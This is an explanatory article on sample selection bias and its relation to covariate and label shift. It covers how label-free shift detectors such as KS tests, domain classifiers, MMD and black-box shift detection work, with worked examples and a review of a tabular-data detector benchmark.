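# Sample selection bias and distribution-shift detectors: which detectors miss it and why

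## What is sample selection bias, and how does it differ from covariate and label shift?

Sample selection bias occurs when a sample differs from the population it is meant to represent because some members of that population were more likely than others to be included. The term comes from econometrics, where much of the data comes from surveys that people can choose whether to answer. In machine learning, it occurs when a model is trained on the records that could be collected and then used on everyone else.

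Sample selection bias affects a survey taken on a busy street because the survey taker rarely meets people who have trouble walking, as Amos Storkey notes in the 2009 volume by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, a problem known in credit scoring as reject inference (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). Hospital records cover only the people who reached the hospital. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, which was trained on data from three healthcare systems and was criticized for generalizing poorly once it was used nationally.

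In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant. The features, x, are the columns the model uses to predict the label, y. The source data are the rows used to build or check the model, and the target data are the new rows that a detector compares with them. Labels for the target data usually arrive late or never. For example, a bank learns only after years whether a borrower has repaid.

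A dataset's joint distribution P(x,y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and label. Its marginal distributions, P(x) and P(y), describe the features alone and the label alone. Of its conditional distributions, P(y|x) gives the probability of each label for a row with known features, and P(x|y) gives the distribution of features within one class. A distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution differs between source and target data. The main kinds of shift differ in which marginal or conditional distribution stays the same.

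Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. In Storkey's example, a model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk attached to a given habit. Label shift, also called prior shift, is a change in the class proportions P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, were motivated by medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During an outbreak, the disease becomes more common, but the symptoms of those who have it stay the same.

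Conditional shift, or concept shift, is a change in P(y|x), the relation between features and label; *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) defines it this way. For example, it happens when a clinic lowers its blood-pressure threshold for recording a patient as hypertensive. Taken literally, this definition also includes most label shifts, because a change in class proportions usually changes P(y|x) too. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, distinguish the two by requiring that a concept shift also change P(x|y).

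Some authors add a causal condition. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the features cause the label, and label shift for problems in which the label causes the features. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) omits this condition and distinguishes the shifts only by which conditional distribution the two datasets share. This is more practical because the causal direction in data such as customer records is often unknown.

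### The selection formula

All three definitions describe the result of a change and leave open how it came about. Selection is one way it can come about, and it has a simple mathematical form, which Zadrozny (2004) brought into machine learning in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. Give every row of the population one more column, the selection indicator s, which is 1 if the row enters the sample and 0 if it does not. Whoever analyses the sample sees only the rows with s=1. By the definition of conditional probability, P(x,y|s=1) times P(s=1) is the probability that a row has features x and label y and also gets in, and so is P(x,y) times P(s=1|x,y). Setting the two equal and dividing gives

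P(x,y|s=1) = P(x,y) · P(s=1|x,y) / P(s=1).

The left side is the distribution in the sample. On the right, P(s=1) is the share of the population that is included. It is the same for every row, so it only rescales the distribution. The bias comes entirely from P(s=1|x,y), the probability that a row with features x and label y is included. If that probability is twice the average for some kind of row, that kind of row is twice as common in the sample as in the population.

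The formula splits into two parts, both of which Matthias Hein uses, in slightly different form, in his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*:

P(x|s=1) = P(x) · P(s=1|x) / P(s=1)

P(y|x,s=1) = (P(s=1|x,y) / P(s=1|x)) · P(y|x)

Here P(s=1|x) is the probability that a row with features x is included, averaged over its possible labels. The first line shows how selection changes the features, which is visible in unlabelled data, and the second shows how it changes the relation between features and label, which can't be observed until labels arrive.

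Selection can only leave rows out, not alter or add them. If a sensor starts to read two degrees too warm, no choice of P(s=1|x,y) can reproduce the resulting shift if the population held no such readings. Because an inclusion probability cannot exceed 1, selection also cannot make any combination of x and y more than 1/P(s=1) times as common in the sample as in the population. Hein points out that this rules out even a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, because the ratio of the shifted density to the original grows without bound in the tail. Moreno-Torres and colleagues conclude that every selection on features can be modelled as covariate shift, but some covariate shifts could not have come from selection.

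### What the selection depends on

Zadrozny sorts selection by what s depends on, and there are four possibilities.

- Selection depends on neither x nor y. The sample is smaller than the population and otherwise faithful to it, so there is no bias. Statisticians who work on missing data say that the absent rows are "missing completely at random".
- Selection depends on x only, so that P(s=1|x,y) = P(s=1|x). The fraction in the formula for P(y|x,s=1) is then 1, and P(y|x) survives intact while P(x) changes. This is covariate shift, and the missing-data name is "missing at random".
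- Selection depends on y only, so that P(s=1|x,y) = P(s=1|y). Now P(x|y) survives and P(y) changes, which is label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues added a name for this one, "missing at random-class".
- Selection depends on both, and every one of the distributions can move. This is "missing not at random". Zadrozny holds that nobody can hope to learn the true relation of label to features from such a sample, unless they also have the variables that governed the selection, and have them for the rejected rows as well as the accepted ones.

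Selection "depends on x only" if, among people with the same x, the chance of being selected does not vary with the label y. In a clinic's records, where x is age, this means that among people of the same age, the ill are no more likely to be included than the healthy. Selection s and label y can still be related overall. If the clinic mostly sees old people, and old people are mostly ill, then its patients will be mostly ill too.

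Zadrozny and Hein had both observed that selection produces covariate shift under this condition. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, proved the converse, so selection yields covariate shift if and only if s and y are independent given x. In the formula for P(y|x,s=1), P(y|x) stays unchanged only if the ratio P(s=1|x,y) / P(s=1|x) equals 1 for every label, which is what independence given x means. The same argument with x and y swapped shows that selection leaves P(x|y) unchanged exactly when s and x are independent given y.

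Although this makes the classification sharp in theory, in practice it depends on which variables the analyst has. Zadrozny gives the example of a model that predicts a treatment's side effects from patients who received it. Doctors do not assign treatments at random, so for selection to depend only on x, x must include everything the doctors considered, even factors with no direct bearing on side effects. Liu and colleagues make this explicit by using a separate symbol for the causes of selection, distinct from the model's features. In their illustration, income, education and disability determine who attends a hospital, while the model predicts heart disease from age, sex and diabetes. If income also affects heart disease, then among people of the same age, sex and diabetes status, those with heart disease may be more or less likely than the rest to appear in the records, purely because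 of their income. Selection then depends on y as well as x, but adding income to the features would remove the dependence on y that income causes.

An intermediate case lies between selection on x or y alone and unrestricted selection on both: the probability of inclusion is the product of a factor that depends on x and a factor that depends on y. Many selection processes do not factor this way, but *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026), which is about combining patient-level data with published summaries, uses sampling weights that do. If the y factor is constant, the result is covariate shift, and if the x factor is constant, it is label shift. The general case is called factorizable joint shift, and Tasche's 2026 paper shows that it always amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round.

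### A thousand rows

In an example population of 1,000 rows, each row has one feature, x, and one label, y, both either 0 or 1. Half the rows have x=1. Of those, 60% have y=1, compared with 20% of the rows with x=0. So there are 300 rows with x=1 and y=1, 200 with x=1 and y=0, 100 with x=0 and y=1, and 400 with x=0 and y=0. Overall, 40% of the rows have y=1.

Suppose we draw three samples, each from the full population. For the first, we select on the feature, keeping a row with probability 0.9 if x=1 and 0.3 if x=0. For the second, we select on the label, with probability 0.9 if y=1 and 0.3 if y=0. For the third, we select on both, with probability 0.9 if x and y are both 1 and 0.3 otherwise. The expected results are below.

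| Share of rows | All 1,000 rows | Selected on x | Selected on y | Selected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows kept | 1,000 | 600 | 540 | 480 |
| with x=1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| with y=1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| with y=1, among rows with x=1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| with y=1, among rows with x=0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| with x=1, among rows with y=1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
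| with x=1, among rows with y=0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Selection on x doesn't change the probability of a positive label given x, which stays at 0.60 when x=1 and 0.20 otherwise. It still raises the overall share of positive labels from 0.40 to 0.50, because the sample now has more rows with x=1, and those are more often positive. A change in class proportions therefore doesn't prove label shift, since covariate shift can also cause it.

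Selection on y doesn't change the distribution of x within each class, so three quarters of the positive rows have x=1 both before and after selection. But it does change P(y|x). Positive rows are three times as likely as negative ones to be selected, so the odds of a positive label triple at every value of x. For x=1 they rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which is a probability of 0.82. Because the odds change by the same factor everywhere, label shift is fairly easy to correct for anyone who knows the selection rates. Hein works out the correction for a two-class model, which should predict the positive class when its probability in the sample exceeds 0.9/(0.9+0.3), or 0.75, rather than one half.

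Selecting rows by y also changed the distribution of x. The share of rows with x=1 rose from 0.50 to 0.61, even though the selection did not use x. With two classes, this change equals the change in P(y=1) times the difference between the classes in how often x=1 occurs, which here is 0.267 × 0.417, or 0.11. It is zero only if the class proportions stay the same or x has the same distribution in both classes, and González and colleagues point out that in the latter case a classifier would have nothing to learn. With three or more classes the changes can cancel, but only by coincidence. Label shift therefore normally changes P(x) as well.

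Label shift, also called prior shift, holds fixed the distribution of features within each class. The distribution over all rows is a mixture of the classes, so it changes when the class proportions do, though the change may be small and hard to find when the classes have similar features. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021), the main benchmark of shift detectors on tabular data, is therefore wrong to state as a general rule that prior shift "assumes unchanged feature distribution". The paper gives this as the reason a domain classifier, a model trained to tell source rows from target rows by their features, is not meant to find prior shift.

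A single shift can satisfy both definitions. González and colleagues describe two classes whose features never overlap, so x determines y with certainty. Changing the class proportions then leaves P(x|y) fixed, as in label shift, and P(y|x) fixed, as in covariate shift. Real classes usually overlap, so the example mainly shows that the two definitions do not exclude each other.

In practice, someone without target labels cannot tell covariate shift from label shift. Suppose the full population is the source data and the 540 rows selected on the label are the target data, with their labels hidden. The only visible change is that the proportion of rows with x=1 rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Someone who assumes covariate shift keeps the old P(y|x) and concludes that 44% of the target rows are positive, while someone who assumes label shift keeps the old P(x|y) and concludes that 67% are. Only the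 second answer is right, but nothing in the feature column shows this. Tasche's 2022 paper makes the general point that choosing between the two from features alone requires an assumption from outside the data, and that the resulting estimates tend to be far apart.

### A disputed term

Researchers agree on the mathematics of selection but not on what the term "sample selection bias" means. The disagreement matters when interpreting a claim that a detector catches or misses this bias.

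Zadrozny describes all four possibilities and then, for practical reasons, limits the term in the rest of that paper to selection that depends on x only. Econometricians usually assume that selection depends on both x and y, because they want to estimate how y truly depends on x. People who build classifiers mostly want good predictions, and for them selection on x only is a workable assumption and more realistic than no selection at all.

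Storkey defines the term in nearly the opposite way. He lists sample selection bias as the form of dataset shift that results from an "unknown sample rejection process", and he requires the rejection to depend on y. Without that dependence, he writes, there is no bias, and the case is simple covariate shift. His definition therefore excludes what Zadrozny calls sample selection bias. Storkey's chapter also wrongly describes Zadrozny's paper as being about selection on y.

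Other papers treat "sample selection bias" and "covariate shift" as near-synonyms. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, by Huang, Smola and colleagues, opens by describing a difference between training and test distributions as "sample selection bias or covariate shift". Its first example is a breast cancer model built from women who attend screening. These women are older than the general population, which is a bias in x. They also have a low risk of cancer because most have been screened before, which the paper itself identifies as a bias in P(y|x). Yet a page later, the method assumes that P(y|x) is unchanged. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), on Japanese labor data, is more careful. It treats covariate shift as one class of selection bias and equates that class with "missing at random".

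Moreno-Torres and colleagues argue that selection bias doesn't belong in a list of shift types because it is a cause of shift, like changes over time or between places. It can produce no shift, covariate shift, label shift, conditional shift or a mixture, depending on what influences the selection variable s. They explicitly say that using the term as a synonym for covariate shift is incorrect.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt treat sample selection bias as a separate type of shift. In their scheme, prior shift changes only P(y), covariate shift changes only P(x), and sample selection bias "impacts both prior and covariate distributions". This does not work as a definition, because in the thousand-row example P(x) and P(y) both change in all three biased samples, including the pure covariate shift and the pure label shift. Telling the kinds of shift apart requires the conditional distributions.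 The benchmark's own simulations support this. One of them, joint subsampling, is less likely to keep a row the further the row lies from the mean of the data. If that distance is measured on the features, as the benchmark's description suggests, selection depends only on x, and by Tasche's result the shift is covariate shift, regardless of how the benchmark classifies it.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues seem to be right. Their broad use of "sample selection bias" follows the formula, in which s may depend on anything, and it suits people running detectors, who seldom know what the selection depended on. But the term then covers shifts that range from easy to very hard to detect, so a detection rate reported for it means little unless the reader knows which rows the experimenters dropped and by what rule.

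In a related problem, called selective labels, the rejected rows have features but no labels. For example, a bank keeps the application forms of people it turned down, so it has x for everyone but y only for those it approved. *Beyond the Training Distribution* addresses selective labels together with covariate shift. This problem is easier than losing whole rows because comparing accepted and rejected applicants shows how selection depended on the features, but the comparison does not show whether selection also depended on y.

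### What it means for a test to flag a shift

Even two random samples from the same population will differ by chance, so a detector has to test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Most detectors use a statistical test for this.

The test's null hypothesis is that source and target rows come from the same distribution. The test measures the difference between the two datasets and uses it to compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The detector flags a shift when the p-value falls below a significance level fixed in advance. This level is usually 0.05, which Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt use as their default.

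Suppose someone knows that half the population has x=1 and receives the 540 rows selected on the label from the earlier thousand. Under the null hypothesis, about 270 of them should have x=1, but 330 do. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million samples, so the detector flags a shift. If the sample were a tenth the size, with 33 of 54 rows having x=1, the bias would be just as strong, but the p-value would be about 0.13 and the detector would not flag a shift.

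Two rates describe a detector's performance over many comparisons. The false-alarm rate is the share of comparisons without any shift that it flags. A well-behaved test at the 0.05 level has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and one can check this by repeatedly splitting the source data at random and comparing the pieces. The detection rate, which statisticians call power and machine-learning papers often call the true positive rate, is the share of real shifts that it flags. In the example with 54 rows, the detection rate is roughly one in three for samples of that size with that bias.

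The detection rate and the false-alarm rate should be read together, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, and lowering the significance level to avoid false alarms makes a detector miss more real shifts. The detection rate is also meaningless without the size of the shift and the number of rows. A p-value above the threshold may only mean that there were too few rows, as the 54 rows show, so it is not evidence that the data are free of bias.

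Without labels for the target data, a test cannot compare P(x,y) between source and target. It can only test the weaker null hypothesis that the features, or a quantity computed from them such as the model's predictions, have the same distribution in both. If selection changes P(y|x) but leaves P(x) unchanged, this weaker hypothesis is true, and more data will not help the test detect the change.

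## How do detectors look for a shift without labels?

Companies usually monitor deployed models without labels because labels arrive late, cost money or never arrive. At the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, for example, returned orders and moderators' decisions reach the data team slowly or not at all (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*). Paying people to label new rows just to check a model can also be a waste, because nobody needs those labels if the model turns out to be stable (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*).

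Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, divide the work of a detector into four stages:

1. Collect a window of source rows and a window of target rows.
2. Summarize each window, for example with a histogram.
3. Compute a number for how much the two summaries differ.
4. Convert that number to a scale with a known meaning, usually a p-value.

Detectors differ mostly in the second stage, how they summarize the data, and the test can only find differences that the summary preserves. The choice of windows in the first stage also matters. Some monitors keep the original data as a permanent source window, and others compare each week with the week before. A week-by-week comparison misses a selection bias that began months ago, because the bias affects both windows equally.

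### Testing one feature at a time

The simplest detector tests each column separately. For numeric columns, the usual test is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the column's cumulative distributions in the source and target data. The cumulative distribution of an age column gives, for every age, the share of rows at or below it. The KS statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two distributions. If 30% of source rows and 42% of target rows are aged 40 or under, and the gap is smaller at every other age, D is 0.12.

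When both samples come from the same continuous distribution, the size of D that chance produces does not depend on what that distribution is. The same critical value therefore works for ages, incomes and temperatures. With m source rows and n target rows, the probability that √(mn/(m+n)) · D reaches some value M by chance is about 2·exp(−2M²). Setting this to 0.05 gives M = 1.358, so for two samples of n rows each the test raises an alarm when

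D > 1.36 · √(2/n).

Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, proved that 2·exp(−2M²) is an upper bound on that probability when both samples have the same number of rows and that number is at least 458. For smaller samples the probability can slightly exceed the bound, but with 100 rows in each sample the excess is under 0.3% of the bound.

Many columns in tabular data are not continuous. For a column of zeros and ones, D is the difference in the share of ones between source and target, and the usual critical value gives somewhat fewer false alarms than intended. Suppose the source data have 1,000 rows, half with x=1. The target data are a separate sample with the same bias as the 540 rows selected on the label, so 61% have x=1. D is 0.11, above the critical value of 0.07, so the test raises an alarm.

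A detector that tests each feature separately runs 20 tests on a dataset with 20 features. If the features are independent and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance by dividing the significance level α by the number of tests, d, so that the detector raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/d. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most d · α/d, or α, however the features are related.

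The formula above, with α/d in place of 0.05, gives these critical values of D for an overall level of 5%:

| Rows in each sample | 1 feature | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.245 | 0.288 |
| 500 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.129 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| 2,000 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.064 |

Going from one feature to 100 raises the threshold for detecting a shift by half, which reduces sensitivity about as much as losing more than half the rows. When features are correlated, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because the tests partly repeat each other. The true false-alarm rate then falls below α, and the detector misses shifts it could have caught. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), the study of image data that most later comparisons build on, used the correction anyway because less strict ones usually require assumptions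 about how the tests depend on each other.

Per-feature tests are suited to covariate shift that changes the distribution of at least one feature, but they ignore relations between features. For example, a population might have two independent features, each 1 in half the rows and 0 in the rest, so that all four combinations are equally common. If a selection process keeps only the rows in which the two features match, each feature is still 1 in half the remaining rows, so neither test has a change to detect.

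### Testing combinations of features

Some detectors first replace the features with a smaller number of weighted sums and then run a KS test on each sum, again with the Bonferroni correction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights from the data. The first sum, or component, varies as much as possible from row to row. Each later component varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The analyst fits the weights once, keeps the first few components, and applies the same weights to source and target rows. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt kept enough components to retain 80% of the variance.

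Sparse random projection draws the weights at random instead. Most are zero, and the rest are plus or minus a constant. In the usual setting, about one weight in √d is nonzero, where d is the number of features, so with 100 features each sum combines about ten. This method is faster than PCA but somewhat less accurate.

Both methods reduce the number of tests. They can also reveal a changed relation between features, because each sum mixes several features. In the matching example, the sum of the two features is 0 for a quarter of the population, 1 for half and 2 for a quarter. In the selected sample, it is 0 for half and 2 for the other half. The KS statistic is 0.25 for that sum but zero for each feature alone.

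Neither PCA nor random projection targets a particular kind of covariate shift. PCA discards the components with the least variance, even if they are the ones that selection changed. Variance also depends on units, so unless the analyst rescales the columns, an income in dollars will outweigh an age in years. Random projection doesn't favor high-variance components, but it also maps many different rows to the same values. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can construct a shift that disappears under such a reduction, but they guess that these shifts are very rare unless someone creates them on purpose.

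### Training a classifier to tell source from target

A domain classifier detects a shift by trying to predict whether a row came from the source or the target dataset. The analyst labels every source row 0 and every target row 1, trains a classifier on half of each dataset, and counts its correct predictions on the held-out half. If source and target rows come from the same distribution, no classifier can be expected to do better than guessing on the held-out rows. The number of correct predictions then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 1,000 held-out rows, a binomial test at the 5% level raises an alarm when accuracy exceeds about 53%.

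This calculation requires equal numbers of source and target rows. With 1,000 source rows and 540 target rows, a classifier that labeled every row "source" would be right 65% of the time even if there were no shift.

A classifier's expected accuracy depends on how much the distributions overlap. In the sample selected on the label, 61% of rows have x=1, compared with 50% in the population. The best classifier predicts "target" when x=1 and "source" otherwise, which is right for 61% of target rows and 50% of source rows, or about 56% overall. That accuracy is high enough to trigger an alarm with 1,000 held-out rows but not with 100. In the matching example, the best classifier predicts "target" when the two features match and is right 75% of the time.

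Only some types of classifier can learn that rule. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can. Logistic regression can't if it uses only the two original features, because it gives each feature a separate weight and adds up the results. More generally, Hinder and colleagues point out that the choice of classifier determines which shifts a detector can find. D3, a popular detector they describe, uses logistic regression by default.

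Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt describe the domain classifier as designed for covariate shift and sample selection bias. It uses whole rows, so it can in principle find any change in the features, including in how they relate to each other. But the analyst has to use half the rows for training, which leaves only the other half for the test, and has to train a new classifier for every new batch, which takes computing time. The test also uses only the number of correct answers, not how confident the classifier was.

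### Comparing the similarity of rows

Kernel tests also use whole rows but need no classifier. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two rows are. A common choice is exp(−r²/σ), where r is the distance between the rows. Its value is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ controls how quickly the value falls, and Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between rows in the combined data.

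The standard kernel statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within source) + (average similarity within target) − 2 · (average similarity between source and target).

If the two datasets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. In the matching example, with σ=1, the average similarity is 0.47 within the population, 0.57 within the selected sample and 0.47 between them. MMD² is therefore about 0.10, even though each feature on its own has the same distribution in both.

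The MMD² values that chance produces depend on the kernel and the data, so detectors usually set the alarm threshold with a permutation test. They pool all the rows, randomly reassign them to "source" and "target", and recompute MMD², typically a few hundred to a thousand times. If there is no shift, the original assignment is no different from a random one. At the 5% level, the detector raises an alarm when the MMD² from the original assignment is larger than 95% of the recomputed values.

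With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in theory the test can detect any change in P(x). But it reduces each pair of rows to one distance, and if selection changes one column out of 300, most of that distance comes from the other 299.

MMD is also slow, because it compares every row with every other. Two samples of 1,000 rows make about two million pairs, and Rabanser and colleagues used at most 1,000 target rows. Pullu and colleagues avoided comparing pairs by using random Fourier features, which convert each row into a few hundred numbers whose averages approximate the kernel calculation. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rows, and they used the method on a table of 137.5 million rows.

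Some monitors use a fixed limit instead of a p-value. For example, Pullu and colleagues measured the average distance between source and target data along random directions and raised an alarm whenever it exceeded 0.05. A fixed limit is simple, but it does not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

### Testing the model's predictions

Black-box shift detection, the standard output-based detector, looks for a shift in the deployed model's predictions instead of its input features. Lipton and colleagues illustrate it with a model that detects pneumonia from X-rays. For months the model classifies about 0.1% of patients as positive, then 5% in one week in January. Because the model is unchanged, the jump must come from a change in the X-rays it receives.

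The hard version uses only the predicted class. It counts how many source and target rows the model assigns to each class and compares the counts with a chi-squared test. For each count, the test calculates the number expected if both datasets had the same class shares, then adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts. Suppose the model predicts the positive class for 500 of 1,000 source rows and 330 of 540 target rows. The chi-squared statistic is then 17.4, above the critical value of 3.84 for two classes at the 5% level, so the detector raises an alarm.

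The soft version runs one KS test per class on the probabilities the model gives that class, and applies the Bonferroni correction for the number of classes. It can find changes that the hard version misses. If the model's confidence in the positive class falls from 95% to 55% for many rows, the distribution of probabilities changes even though the predicted classes stay the same.

With two classes, the correction is unnecessary because the two probabilities add up to 1, which makes the two KS tests the same test. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt point out that dividing the level by two then lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.5% and reduces detection power, but that tuning the threshold can restore the lost power.

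Lipton and colleagues designed black-box detection for label shift, and for that case they proved that it works. Write ŷ for the predicted class. The model computes ŷ from x alone, and label shift leaves P(x|y) unchanged, so P(ŷ|y) is unchanged too. These probabilities form the confusion matrix, C. Each column stands for one true class and gives the shares of its rows that the model assigns to each predicted class. Adding up over the true classes gives

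predicted class shares = C × true class shares.

This holds in both the source and the target data, with the same C. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

change in predicted shares = C × change in true shares.

If C is invertible, the right side is zero only when the true shares have not changed, so any change in P(y) changes the predicted shares. With two classes, C is invertible whenever the model predicts "positive" at different rates for truly positive and truly negative rows.

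In the thousand-row example, a model that predicts the more likely class predicts y=1 exactly when x=1, so its predicted positive share is the share of rows with x=1. Selection on the label raises the true positive share by 0.27 but the predicted share by only 0.11, to 0.61. The predicted share changes by 0.42 times as much as the true share because the model classifies 75% of positive rows and 33% of negative rows as positive, a difference of 0.42. With a perfect model, this factor would be 1. Solving the same equation for the true positive share gives (0.61 − 0.33)/0.42 = 0.67, without using target labels.

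The proof requires that P(x|y) stay the same, that every class in the target data also occur in the source data, and that C be invertible. The model does not have to be accurate or well calibrated. A very rare class can break the third condition, because if the model never predicts that class, C has a row of zeros. The soft version may still work if the model gives the rare class a higher average probability on examples that belong to it than on other examples. The proof also applies to whole distributions, so it does not guarantee that a shift in a small batch will raise an alarm.

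For other kinds of shift, a real change in the distribution of predictions always means that P(x) has changed, but P(x) can also change without affecting that distribution. Black-box detection discards any feature information that doesn't affect the model's output. Its advantages are that it reduces hundreds of columns to one number per class and requires no extra model.

You can't tell from an alarm which kind of shift occurred, so the reverse calculation is safe only if label shift is known to be the cause. For the sample selected on the feature, the calculation gives a positive share of 100%, but the true share is 50%.

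### Batches and single rows

Shift detectors test a whole batch, while outlier detectors score one row at a time. An isolation forest, for example, splits the data at random and gives a row a high anomaly score if only a few splits separate it from the others. Hinder and colleagues describe turning such a tool into a shift detector by averaging the scores over a batch and raising an alarm when the average goes up.

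An outlier detector that scores rows one at a time can miss selection bias because selection only leaves rows out. If the source data represent the population and the target data are a biased sample from it, every target row is an ordinary member of that population. Only the proportions of different kinds of rows have changed, which no single row can show. An outlier detector has a better chance when the source data are the biased sample and the model is then used on the whole population, because the target data may include kinds of rows that selection had almost entirely removed from the source data.

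Rabanser and colleagues explain that the domain classifier can rank rows by how confidently it assigns them to the target data, though it cannot establish whether a particular row is an outlier. After an alarm, an analyst can look at the top-ranked rows to see which kinds have become more common.

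## What did the main benchmark on tabular data find?

In 2021, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt of the software company Dataiku published the main comparison of label-free detectors on tabular data. They tested six detectors on ten kinds of simulated shift, four of which they classed as selection bias. Three of the four detectors that work on the features caught two of these biases in every run. But all six detectors missed joint subsampling, which thins out the rows far from the mean of the data, more often than not.

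### How the benchmark worked

The 21 datasets come from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle. Each is a classification problem, and the subjects range from census records and insurance quotes to particle physics. The smallest dataset has 5,000 rows and the largest nearly 490,000, with between 5 and 370 features. Some have classes of almost equal size, while in the credit card data only 0.17% of the rows are fraud.

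For each dataset, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt set aside 1,000 rows and trained a random forest on them with the default settings of scikit-learn, a software library. The black-box detectors used this model's predictions. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used the same 1,000 rows to set the weights for PCA and random projection. From the remaining rows, they drew 2,000 source rows and 2,000 target rows, then applied a shift to the target rows only. They repeated the draw five times. In the smallest dataset, the five draws could only reshuffle the same 4,000 rows, so they are not independent trials.

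Each detector then compared source and target samples of 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rows at the 0.05 significance level. The six base detectors were the hard and soft black-box detectors, a random-forest domain classifier, and KS tests on the raw features, on random projections and on PCA components. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also tried combining detectors and tuning the thresholds to each dataset.

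The ten shift types came in 19 settings. Two types are label shifts: "knock-out" removes 25% or 40% of the majority class, and "only-one" leaves nothing but rows of a single minority class. Four types alter the features. Small or medium Gaussian noise affects half or all of the rows and half or all of the features, which accounts for eight of the 19 settings. Two adversarial attacks, called ZOO and Boundary, change a quarter or half of the rows slightly, in a way that makes the model switch its predicted class. The other four types are the selection biases:

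- Joint subsampling keeps a row with a probability that falls as the row lies further from the mean of the data.
- Feature-by-feature subsampling treats the features separately and tends to drop rows with low values.
- Under-sampling keeps half of the rows, choosing those close to the minority class. The rule, NearMiss-3, comes from a library for rebalancing datasets.
- Over-sampling replaces half of the rows with new ones, interpolated between existing rows.

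These four have less in common than their shared label suggests. Joint subsampling and feature-by-feature subsampling select rows using only the features, so by Tasche's result both are strictly covariate shift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt describe the selection as "implicitly dependent on the class", but this only means that the class is related to the features. Under-sampling uses the class directly, because its rule depends on which rows belong to the minority class. Over-sampling isn't selection, because it creates new rows, whereas selection can only leave rows out.

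Knock-out, by contrast, is selection on the label, although the benchmark lists it under prior shift. It keeps each majority-class row with probability 0.75 or 0.6 and keeps every other row. The company's naming was also inconsistent. Dataiku's *Towards Reliable MLOps with Drift Detectors*, an undated blog post on a similar trial, groups under-sampling and over-sampling as "covariate resampling shift".

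### Detection rates at 1,000 rows

The table gives the detection rate of each base detector with samples of 1,000 rows, averaged over the 21 datasets.

| Simulated shift | Hard black-box | Soft black-box | Domain classifier | Per-feature | Random projection | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint subsampling | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Feature-by-feature subsampling | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
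| Under-sampling | 0.04 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Over-sampling | 0.02 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Knock-out | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Only-one | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Small Gaussian noise | 0.04 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial, ZOO | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
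| Adversarial, Boundary | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Some kinds of selection bias are much easier to detect than others. The domain classifier flagged under-sampling in every run on every dataset, but joint subsampling in only one run out of ten. Its average detection rate over the four selection biases is 0.70, which is close to its rate for feature-by-feature subsampling but not for the other three. A single detection rate for "selection bias" from this benchmark therefore mostly reflects the mix of simulations.

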